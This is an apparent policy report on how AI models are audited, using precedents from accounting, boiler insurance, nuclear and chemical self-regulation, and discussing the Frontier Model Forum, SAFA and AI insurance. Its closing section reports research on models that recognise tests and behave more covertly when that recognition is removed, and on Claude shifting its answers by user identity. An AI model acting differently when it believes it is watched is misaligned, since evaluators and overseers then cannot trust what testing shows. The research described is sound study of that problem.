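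Congress responded in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the members of such units and by forbidding managers to interfere with them. It kept delegation, however. The FAA's acting head had told senators that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. Governments that want to examine AI models are also short of specialists, so they will probably delegate too. If they do, the rules on who appoints, promotes and dismisses the checkers will matter as much as the audit standard.

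### Access as a form of payment

Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, worries that AI evaluation could repeat a problem with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Bond sellers paid the agencies that rated their bonds and could shop around for a good rating. She wants companies and governments to pool money to pay AI evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

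Bond ratings since the financial crisis are a discouraging precedent for assigning auditors. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to new bonds of the riskier kinds. The final law reduced this to a study by the SEC, which never set up the system. The agencies and their customers had strong reasons to resist, and AI developers may also resist being assigned an auditor, whether or not they support pooled funding.

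Pooled money would not entirely remove the pressure either, because developers could still refuse to show an evaluator their next model. The evaluator METR has said it does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models. Yet one of its staff, Rif Saurous, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers because they want to be invited back. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, has heard the same from other evaluators.

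*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews audit systems in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection, and treats auditors' independence and their access as separate problems. In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter that addresses both. They want developers to admit several evaluation groups, give them the same access as the company's own safety staff, and leave them full control over what they publish. A developer that admitted several groups would gain less by excluding a critical one. But developers would still choose whom to invite, whereas a law could guarantee access to any auditor the state assigned.

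### An inspector for the auditors

Until 2002, American accounting firms mostly checked one another. Deloitte reviewed Arthur Andersen's auditing practice and gave it a clean report, which Andersen announced in January 2002, a month after its client Enron went bankrupt. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act replaced this system with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) for audits of listed companies.

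The PCAOB registers audit firms, writes auditing standards, inspects the firms' work and can fine or bar them. It inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least every three years. The SEC appoints the board's five members, only two of whom may be accountants, and approves its budget. Most of the money comes from a compulsory fee on listed companies.

Inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator, review selected audits to judge whether the auditor had enough evidence for her opinion. They found too little evidence in 46 per cent of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. They deliberately pick risky audits, so these figures exaggerate how bad auditing is in general. Some countries kept the inspectors out, which allowed the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux to compare foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could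 inspect with those it could not. His 2016 study found that the auditors open to inspection were more willing to warn that a client might fail, which suggests that inspection makes auditors somewhat braver.

The PCAOB's history is also a warning. Employees leaked confidential lists of upcoming inspections to KPMG, a firm they inspected and hoped to join, and American prosecutors brought charges in 2018. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC. The Senate dropped the plan on procedural grounds, but the PCAOB's head left that summer at the request of the SEC's new chairman, and the SEC approved a smaller PCAOB budget for 2026.

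Brundage and colleagues want a comparable body for AI auditors, and Manheim and colleagues want a standing board to write the standards. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse with wider duties. It would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from developers to support new audit firms, and assign an auditor to each audit. The proposal combines the accreditation body's job with two elements of the Gujarat experiment.

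The weakness is that the fees are optional, so a developer that expects a bad report could stay out unless its customers or the law required an audit through the clearinghouse. Nicholas Garcia and Siegel Singh also argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence. They want Congress to keep a role for agencies in overseeing private auditors. But the agency that assigns the auditors would face the same influence, and a White House friendly to one developer could arrange for it to get a lenient auditor.

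### Capture and closed doors

Any overseer of AI auditors would have to recruit from the few people who understand frontier models, most of whom have worked, or would like to work, for a developer or an evaluator. The KPMG case shows the risk when inspectors hope for a job at the firm they inspect. A waiting period before inspectors may join a firm they have inspected would help, but it would also deter some of the best candidates.

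Licensing could also shut out newcomers. Four firms audit nearly all the largest American listed companies, and when Andersen collapsed, its clients could choose only from those four. A demanding licence for AI auditors, if introduced now, would favour firms that can afford lawyers and compliance staff, and those firms are not always good at finding dangerous behaviour in a model.

Some of the most useful findings about AI have come from people who weren't hired to look for them. Raji and colleagues point out that the US government's regular tests of face recognition failed for years to measure differences between racial groups. Gender Shades, an outside project, changed that by testing commercial systems on its own initiative. The government then found that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men.

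AB 1405 covers only audits of the controls a company needs to obey state law, so a university group that tests a public chatbot would not normally need to register. Legislators who write stricter licensing laws could keep that limit.

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, also objects that organisations tend to do the minimum when they get an assessment only because the law demands one, and that the assessor may then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can prevent audits done for show. Evidence from Gujarat partly supports her, since factories there had bought the cheapest acceptable audit for years and the better rules still changed their behaviour.

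For now, a register of auditors with rules of conduct and a power to remove people looks more sensible than an entrance examination. There is no agreement on what a competent AI auditor must know, so an examination would probably test whatever today's largest firms are good at. Experience with registered auditors could later show what an examination should cover.

### The auditors available in 2026

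There are few specialists. METR, an independent non-profit since 2023, has a few dozen staff. Donors fund it, and its largest publicly announced grant was about $17 million, in 2024. Irregular, a security company that tests models for developers, announced $80 million from investors in 2025. The PCAOB, which only checks other auditors, had a budget of about $400 million that year.

Demand for external auditors is growing. All six companies that signed the White House accord need them, and firms that already sell security audits hope to get some of the work. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which certified Anthropic. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) warns that the accord doesn't define auditors' qualifications or independence, so two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

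Her company would benefit from the accreditation she recommends. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary tagged to A-LIGN, another security assessor, also calls for rules. Its summary argues that they would stop careless competitors from undercutting careful ones. The argument serves A-LIGN's interests, but it is correct, because buyers who can't tell a good audit from a bad one will tend to choose the cheaper one.

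Desai accepts that people who test models and people who audit companies have different skills, and that neither group can assess everything. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants has begun to combine the two kinds of assessment by pairing its SOC 2 report on security controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Desai also warns that small developers may not be able to afford a process designed for the largest ones.

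### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also depend on what a developer's employees feel free to tell them. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three researchers. The Straits Times article *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* names them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni and reports that the alleged violations included work with an outside organisation that evaluates models.

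Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him because of how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the three published a letter to the company's safety bodies saying they feared the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from speaking openly. The letter said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

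OpenAI denies this. In a statement on 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information. They said they had found a breach that went "beyond what's outlined in the letter", but gave no details, saying they generally keep employment matters private. They also said that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it was completing contracts with outside safety assessors.

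Outsiders cannot tell who is right about the dismissal, because the company holds the evidence. OpenAI may have had good grounds for it, since an evaluator's visit does not entitle every employee to share whatever secrets they choose. But even a justified dismissal can make other employees cautious if they do not know exactly what they may share.

The law gives financial auditors some help with this problem. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act forbids a listed company's directors and officers from coercing or misleading its auditor. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers to the attorney general, to federal authorities or to particular people inside the company, but not those who report them to an outside evaluator. The November report would extend protection to contractors and former employees. A law could also specify what staff may tell an assigned auditor and forbid the developer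 from punishing them for it.

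## Enforcement without a statute: insurers and industry bodies

Most proposals for stronger AI audits depend on new laws, which may take years to pass. In other industries, private insurers and industry bodies have enforced safety rules without waiting for legislation, and both now have counterparts in AI. An insurer can refuse to cover a company that takes too many risks, and an industry body can put pressure on its members.

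### The insurers who inspected boilers

In the 1850s a steam boiler exploded in the United States almost every four days, according to *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler*, the insurer's account of its own origins. In 1865 an explosion on the Mississippi steamer *Sultana* killed more than 1,800 people. The members of the Polytechnic Club in Hartford, Connecticut, thought regular inspection could prevent many such disasters, which many factory owners considered acts of God.

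The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded on 30 June 1866, sold inspection and insurance together. Its inspectors had a reason to be strict, because the company paid when a boiler they had passed blew up. Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* printed the company's figures for one early February, when inspectors made 180 visits, examined 332 boilers, did 84 internal examinations and tested 18 boilers under hydraulic pressure. In HSB's *The Company*, the insurer claims that its "Hartford Standards" quickly became the specifications for designing, building and maintaining boilers.

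Insurers could influence only owners who wanted insurance, and their inspectors could miss defects that were out of sight. On 20 March 1905, an old boiler at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, exploded and killed 58 people. Investigators blamed a crack hidden in a riveted seam where two plates overlapped. Massachusetts then set up a Board of Boiler Rules, with seats for boiler makers, users, operating engineers and insurers, and in 1907 the board issued the first state code for building boilers.

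Ohio followed in 1911, but other states and cities wrote different rules, so a boiler that was legal in one place could be illegal in the next. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) appointed a committee to write a common code. Its chairman, John Stevens, had served on the Massachusetts board. The code, dated 1914, allowed lengthwise overlapping seams only on small, low-pressure boilers. States then adopted it into law one by one. In 1919 their chief inspectors founded a national board to agree on qualifications for inspectors. Many states let insurers' qualified employees do the legally required inspections.

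Hartford had been inspecting boilers for about 40 years before any state had a full construction code. Its methods and inspectors remained in use afterward, but it took a disaster and a series of state laws to reach owners who did not buy insurance.

Fire insurers did something similar for electricity. William Merrill, an electrical inspector, went to Chicago to check the wiring at the 1893 world's fair, and in 1894 he opened a small testing laboratory there with insurers' money. It became Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which tested products and published lists of those that passed. Insurers and city inspectors relied on the lists, so manufacturers had a strong commercial reason to submit their products. But UL did not insure the products, so when it passed a faulty lamp, the fire insurers paid for the damage. UL therefore had a weaker incentive to be strict than Hartford did.

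### An insurance policy for AI agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, wants to combine standards, testing and insurance for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as answering customers' calls. Fortune (2025) reported that it launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including the Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann. Two of its staff co-wrote the paper by Brundage and colleagues.

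AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* explains that the controls correspond to threats in two existing catalogues: MITRE ATLAS, which lists attacks on AI systems, and a list by OWASP, a software-security group, of the ten main dangers for agents. Some of the controls, such as keeping logs and telling people that they are talking to a machine, also appear in other standards.

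AIUC also uses existing auditors. Schellman, which certified Anthropic under ISO/IEC 42001, became the first authorised AIUC-1 auditor, and BSI offers an audit of a company's policies and operational controls through its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. The certificates are due to appear in a security registry that the Cloud Security Alliance already runs. Testing the agent itself has the least precedent in management standards. Sensiba, another auditor, says that an agent must be tested with thousands of hostile prompts before it is certified, and that an auditor reviews the code, settings and logs of the product in use. AIUC repeats its technical tests and updates the standard every quarter, which suits a changing product much better than a yearly audit.

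The first company with both a certificate and insurance was ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices and voice agents. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) reports that the policy, backed by established insurers, covers data leaks and financial losses caused by an agent's false statements. The losses from a false statement can be small. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$800 after its chatbot misled a passenger about bereavement fares. Insurers know how to price many small claims of this kind.

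ElevenLabs also claims that agents built on its platform may already meet up to 75 per cent of the requirements, according to *ElevenLabs introduces AI agent insurance for enterprise voice AI deployment*. That would make certification cheaper for its customers. But AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so each company decides what to submit. A buyer has to check that the certificate covers the agent, tools and model version it plans to use.

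Zeltser's main concern is that one company, AIUC, writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. He cites the security writer Zack Korman, who sees a conflict of interest at every step, and compares the arrangement to credit ratings before 2008. AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC directly.

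Hartford also wrote specifications, inspected boilers and paid for explosion damage, so combining these jobs does not have to make inspections lenient. The founders' argument depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears itself, which a sensible buyer would ask about. If the established insurers behind its policies bear nearly all of it, AIUC is closer to a rating agency.

AIUC-1 is least demanding about the largest harms. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists two controls under "society", which are to "implement or document" guardrails against cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse. Zeltser advises buyers to look closely at the tests in this area, because a company can use documents alone to satisfy controls that rest on judgement. An AIUC-1 certificate is useful evidence that an agent resists common attacks on a customer-service line, but, like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, it offers little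 assurance about catastrophic misuse.

### Pricing a disaster that has not happened

Some large insurers have instead sought to avoid covering AI risks. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion at the time. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues want governments to approve or reject such requests quickly, and to require frontier developers that sell to the state to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks.

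Exclusions could help a company like AIUC. If an ordinary business policy no longer covers a chatbot's mistakes, a hospital that wants to use one has a reason to buy special cover and to pass whatever test the insurer sets. But most companies don't have to insure against AI losses, so a high price or a demanding inspection may lead them to go without cover.

An insurer starts with the expected loss, which is the chance of an accident multiplied by its cost. An insurer that saw about 90 boiler explosions a year could estimate the yearly rate to within about 20 per cent, but insurers have almost no AI catastrophes to count. Suppose six developers have each operated for four years without causing a $10 billion disaster. If each had a 12 per cent chance of disaster every year, the chance of no disasters in those 24 company-years would be just under 5 per cent (0.88^24). The record therefore rules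 out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a yearly chance above about 12 per cent at each company. The expected loss per developer could be almost nothing or as much as $1.2 billion a year.

Many losses from AI may also happen at once. Boilers mostly exploded one at a time, so premiums from thousands of safe factories paid for the few that blew up. But thousands of businesses may use the same AI model, and one flaw could affect all of them on the same day. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but could not afford a single provider's mistake that led to thousands of claims at once.

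Insurers do cover some risks with little loss data. They insured satellites when only a few had flown, and they use engineering models to help price earthquake risk. Evaluators' tests might one day support a similar model for AI, but geologists have centuries of earthquake records and a reasonable understanding of the causes. Until AI insurers have comparable evidence, their main tool is to cap what they pay. A capped policy can still give the insurer a reason to inspect, but the premium will reflect only the insured part of the harm.

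In 1957 private insurers would cover an American nuclear reactor for only $60 million, so Congress passed the Price–Anderson Act, which added $500 million from the government and limited operators' liability to the total. A 1975 amendment began to replace the government's share with contributions from the industry. If an accident costs more than the private insurance covers, every reactor operator has to help pay, including those with perfect records, so each has a financial interest in how the others run their plants.

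### How nuclear operators policed one another

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but nobody had passed a clear warning to the operators at Three Mile Island. Public support for nuclear power fell from 69 per cent in 1977 to 46 per cent in 1979, according to *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an opinion piece in Live Science. The piece recommends the nuclear industry's response to the accident as a model for AI companies.

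That response was the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the utilities founded in December 1979. Its first head was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired vice admiral who had commanded the first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*. Many of its early staff had also served in the nuclear navy under Admiral Hyman Rickover. Rickover's crews followed written procedures exactly, trained constantly, reported small faults and faced regular examinations by outside teams. Their commanders were personally responsible for the reactor.

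INPO adapted these practices for private companies. Every two years or so, a team that includes engineers on loan from other utilities spends about two weeks at a plant. The team watches people work, reads records, and checks whether the plant has acted on INPO's warnings about accidents elsewhere. INPO sends its findings to the company in confidence and grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

Rickover could remove an officer who did badly, but INPO could not dismiss anyone at a utility. It relied partly on embarrassment, telling the industry's chief executives about one another's grades at a private annual meeting. Utilities also had a financial incentive, because a mutual insurer they owned, now called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), required its members to belong to INPO and linked premiums to the grades.

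The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant, provided the strongest pressure. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), recounts how INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's criticism had far more effect once the plant had stopped earning money. INPO's president told the owner's board that senior management was to blame, and the company's two top executives soon left.

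American reactors became more reliable, with unplanned automatic shutdowns falling from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one by the mid-1990s. But the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so the improvement can't all be credited to INPO. Neither body prevented a near miss at Davis-Besse, where leaking acid had corroded the reactor's lid for years before workers found a large hole in it in 2002. The plant's operator was part of FirstEnergy, the utility where the 2003 blackout began.

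The drawback of this system is its secrecy. Campaigners sued the NRC for reports that INPO had given it, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC keep them confidential because INPO had supplied them voluntarily. Engineers may well speak more openly in private, but people who live near a plant cannot see its grade.

### The chemical industry's velvet glove

American chemical companies faced a similar loss of trust after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent to 14 per cent during the 1980s. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to take part. Jennifer Nash, who studies such programmes, observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts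 or considers inherently unsafe.

Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, covering more than 100 management practices. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, note that the codes set no limits on pollution. A company had to reduce its waste continually, but it chose its own targets and could in theory comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed itself annually and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it never had.

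King and Lenox tested the programme with emissions reports that large plants must file with the US Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of those companies were members. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a mild solvent. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and type of product, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. They then compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

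King and Lenox found that members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, tended to be dirtier than other companies in the same business and improved more slowly after the programme began. They think companies with poor records had the most to gain from joining, because membership made them look like everyone else. With no outside checks, these companies could enjoy a better reputation while doing little of the work.

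When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have looked dirtier than they were because they reported their emissions more carefully. The safest conclusion is that the study found no sign that membership sped up improvement. Emissions across the industry nearly halved during the period, and King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to companies outside it.

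In "Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?" (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that Responsible Care plants polluted about 16 per cent more than they would have outside the programme. But in a companion study that year, they found that membership made an accident about 69 per cent less likely. One explanation is that accidents damage a company's own plant, while ordinary pollution mostly harms its neighbours. If so, a code without penalties can help a company protect itself but does much less to protect other people.

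The industry responded to its critics. An industry representative told The Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that the codes had given way to a modern management system, with compulsory third-party verification for security. According to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a federal report credited the King and Lenox study with directly helping to improve Responsible Care. The article concludes that effective programmes usually have outside pressure, impartial checks and a forum for changing the rules.

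### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI safety, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The table compares the Forum with INPO and Responsible Care, using King and Lenox's findings for Responsible Care.

| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties for a poor performer | A bad grade in front of other chief executives, and higher premiums | Expulsion, which the association never used | None in its published work |
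| Regulator behind the body | The NRC, which can close a plant | Environmental agencies enforced the law, but not the codes | The EU and some American states enforce AI laws, but not the Forum's advice |
| Exposure to another member's accident | Shared bills, and the risk of losing public consent for every plant | Damage to the industry's reputation | Damage to the industry's reputation, though rivals may gain customers |
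| Peer review | Confidential inspections by visiting teams | None; companies assessed themselves | Confidential sharing of threats, without inspections |

The Frontier Model Forum is most like INPO in sharing warnings, of the kind that the operators at Three Mile Island lacked. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about weaknesses in models, threats such as attempts to break into them, and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had shared collections of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards, and had used the information to improve their systems. The Forum's own report is the only evidence for those improvements.

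INPO also inspects plants to check whether they have acted on its warnings. Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports by the end of July 2026, but no similar review of a member. The Forum does borrow from other fields. Its draft severity scale for jailbreaks, described in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, resembles the CVSS scale that security staff use for software flaws.

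The Frontier Model Forum's advice on outside assessment is also lenient. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes what members do or have considered, "rather than prescribed standards", because none existed. It recommends outside assessment in "appropriate contexts" and leaves the timing and depth to the developer. A member that never invited an outside evaluator would break no rule in the document. The Forum said it would publish a follow-up connecting its terms to established standards for testing and accreditation, but no such title was on its publication list a year later.

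A regulator is the hardest thing for a voluntary body to supply. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that sharing information with other developers should not trigger a duty to report it to a government, because companies would then share less. INPO's experience gives this argument some support, since operators cooperated partly because their reports stayed confidential. But King and Lenox note that INPO twice gave the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. Because INPO could disclose its assessments, it had power over a company that ignored its warnings. An AI industry body could keep ordinary warnings private and still reserve the right to report a member that refused to fix a serious danger.

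Competition is harder to overcome. American utilities of the 1980s mostly had local monopolies, so an engineer from one company could spend two weeks in another's control room without either company revealing much of commercial value. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their training methods closely. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that failed self-regulation often harms a whole industry. But an AI developer may also win business from a rival whose model has just caused a scandal. OpenAI and Anthropic did test each other's public models in 2025, so limited peer review is possible. Elon Musk has since proposed that competing developers test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

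Penalties could also violate competition law, which limits what rivals may agree to do to one another. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for a narrow exemption that would let developers coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, answered that he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. His concern is reasonable, because a safety body run by the largest developers could set rules that their smaller competitors could not afford to follow.

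### A standards authority without a regulator

On 15 September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a new standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The body's planned name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

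SAFA would do more than the Forum. It would support outside testing before release, set incident-reporting rules, specify how developers should carry out their voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors, according to Li Jia's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which relays The Information's reporting. It could therefore write the shared standards that signatories of the White House accord have promised to develop. The founders had not settled whether SAFA would test models itself or who would have to join. They did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many developers of open models.

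SAFA is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that supervises American stockbrokers (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). FINRA writes rules, examines firms, and can fine or expel them. But federal law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to join, and the SEC approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. A broker expelled from FINRA therefore generally has to stop trading with the public, while a developer expelled from SAFA could keep selling its models unless customers or insurers insisted on membership.

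The White House had drafted an order to create a public-private body, but the plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia objected. The White House then told the three developers to agree on standards among themselves first. Anthropic has since circulated a draft federal bill that would supply part of what SAFA lacks. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would review each large developer and would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model. The draft is one of several competing proposals in Congress and would also override some state laws on AI safety.

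Developers could create some pressure themselves in the meantime. If they founded a mutual insurer like NEIL, each would help pay for the others' accidents and so have a reason to look closely at the others' practices. The insurer could charge more to a developer with a poor safety grade and refuse one that kept inspectors out. A developer refused insurance could still release its models, but it would have to tell its business customers that the rest of the industry would not insure it.

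## What earlier codes do not supply: testing and watching AI models

An insurer that sets premiums by safety grade needs someone to work out the grades. INPO's inspectors could grade nuclear plants because engineers broadly agreed on what a well-run plant looked like. AI evaluators have less shared knowledge to rely on. They have to discover what a model can do, but the model may behave differently during the test, and the developer may change it a week later. Most of these problems have a fairly close parallel in car safety, medicine or pollution control, though people often call them unprecedented.

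### What a capability test measures

An evaluator usually gives a model a set of questions or tasks and scores the responses. Some tests measure abilities, such as hacking, and others look for bad conduct, such as lying or doing things nobody asked for, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A hacking test might consist of 50 exercises on practice networks, scored by the share the model completes.

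A model that completes a test exercise clearly has the ability being tested. A failure is much weaker evidence, because a better prompt or a new tool might have changed the result. Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed such techniques in "AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" (2023) and estimated that most improved a model's score more than a fivefold increase in training computation would. People who use a model a year after its release may therefore get considerably better results from it than the evaluator did.

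A test can also miss a dangerous capability by chance. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of success each time it tries a difficult attack. An evaluator who lets it try 50 times has a 61 per cent chance of seeing only failures (0.99^50). A criminal who lets it try 500 times has a 99 per cent chance of at least one success.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra pointed out around 1970 that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. Companies that hire penetration testers therefore keep their firewalls even when the testers find nothing. By contrast, most frontier safety frameworks let an AI developer go without the stricter safeguards if a model shows no dangerous ability in tests.

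Nobody has settled how much testing is enough. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that researchers can't yet evaluate even the simplest AI systems well, and that groups of interacting agents are harder still. Developers admit to gaps too. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic argued in November 2026 that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

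### Crash tests and drug trials

A crash test is also artificial, but decades of injury research connect the forces on a dummy to broken bones in real drivers. AI evaluators have little comparable research to connect a score on biology questions to the chance that someone will build a weapon.

Crash tests also show that manufacturers who know the test may improve mainly what it measures. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, began crashing cars so that only the outer quarter of the front, on the driver's side, hit a barrier. Carmakers strengthened their designs. In 2016 the Institute tried the same crash on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating for the driver's side. Only one did well enough for the top rating again. Some carmakers had strengthened mainly the side the Institute tested, though they had not cheated.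 Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and protect those measures against this kind of gaming, which probably means keeping some tests secret.

AI evaluators can reuse the method of randomised drug trials almost unchanged. To find out whether a model helps novices with laboratory work, researchers can give it to a randomly chosen half of them and compare the two groups' results. Randomisation balances the novices' talent across the groups on average, as it does patients' health in a drug trial.

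Tests of AI models, like drug trials, can miss rare harms. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has about a three-in-four chance of missing it. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports after they approve a drug. But a drug's chemistry stays the same after the trial, and patients do not search for ways to make it more harmful. An AI developer can't rely on either, so AI safety has to depend more on monitoring after release than drug safety does.

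### Models that behave differently when tested

During a clumsy test of political flattery in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 told evaluators it thought they were testing it, Fortune (2025) reported. Researchers from Apollo Research and MATS, a training programme, had already used 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets to measure how well earlier models could tell tests from real use. The models were surprisingly good at it, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*.

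A model's ability to recognise a test is a problem if it changes how the model behaves. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a researcher describes an experiment in which the team edited models' written reasoning. When the team deleted passages noting that the model was in a test, the model's covert behaviour increased. When they inserted similar passages into other reasoning, covert behaviour decreased. Recognising a test therefore seems to cause some of the good conduct that evaluators see, although the researcher said the team did not fully understand the effect.

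A model may also respond to who is asking. In August 2026, Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, published a study of this by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *User awareness in frontier models*. They mainly used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which shows the model the email address of a logged-in user. They prepared 280 user identities in four groups of 70:

- well-known people in AI, with an emphasis on safety researchers
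- invented people with the same employers
- celebrities from outside AI
- ordinary Americans, as a baseline.

For each identity, Claude did four kinds of tasks where the user's identity should not have mattered. It said what it would do in an ethical dilemma and how confident it was of acting that way, estimated its chance of solving a hard problem, graded an answer, and responded to borderline harmful requests.

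The average effects were small. With well-known AI figures, Claude's confidence in its own conduct was 1.4 percentage points lower than with ordinary users, its estimate for hard problems was 1.5 points lower, and its grades were 0.11 points lower out of 10. The invented colleagues produced smaller shifts in the same direction, so an employer's name accounts for only part of the effect. Some individuals had a much larger effect. Claude's confidence fell by 5 points with Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic. On average, Claude did not refuse borderline requests from the well-known AI figures less often, but its suspicion varied a lot from person to person.

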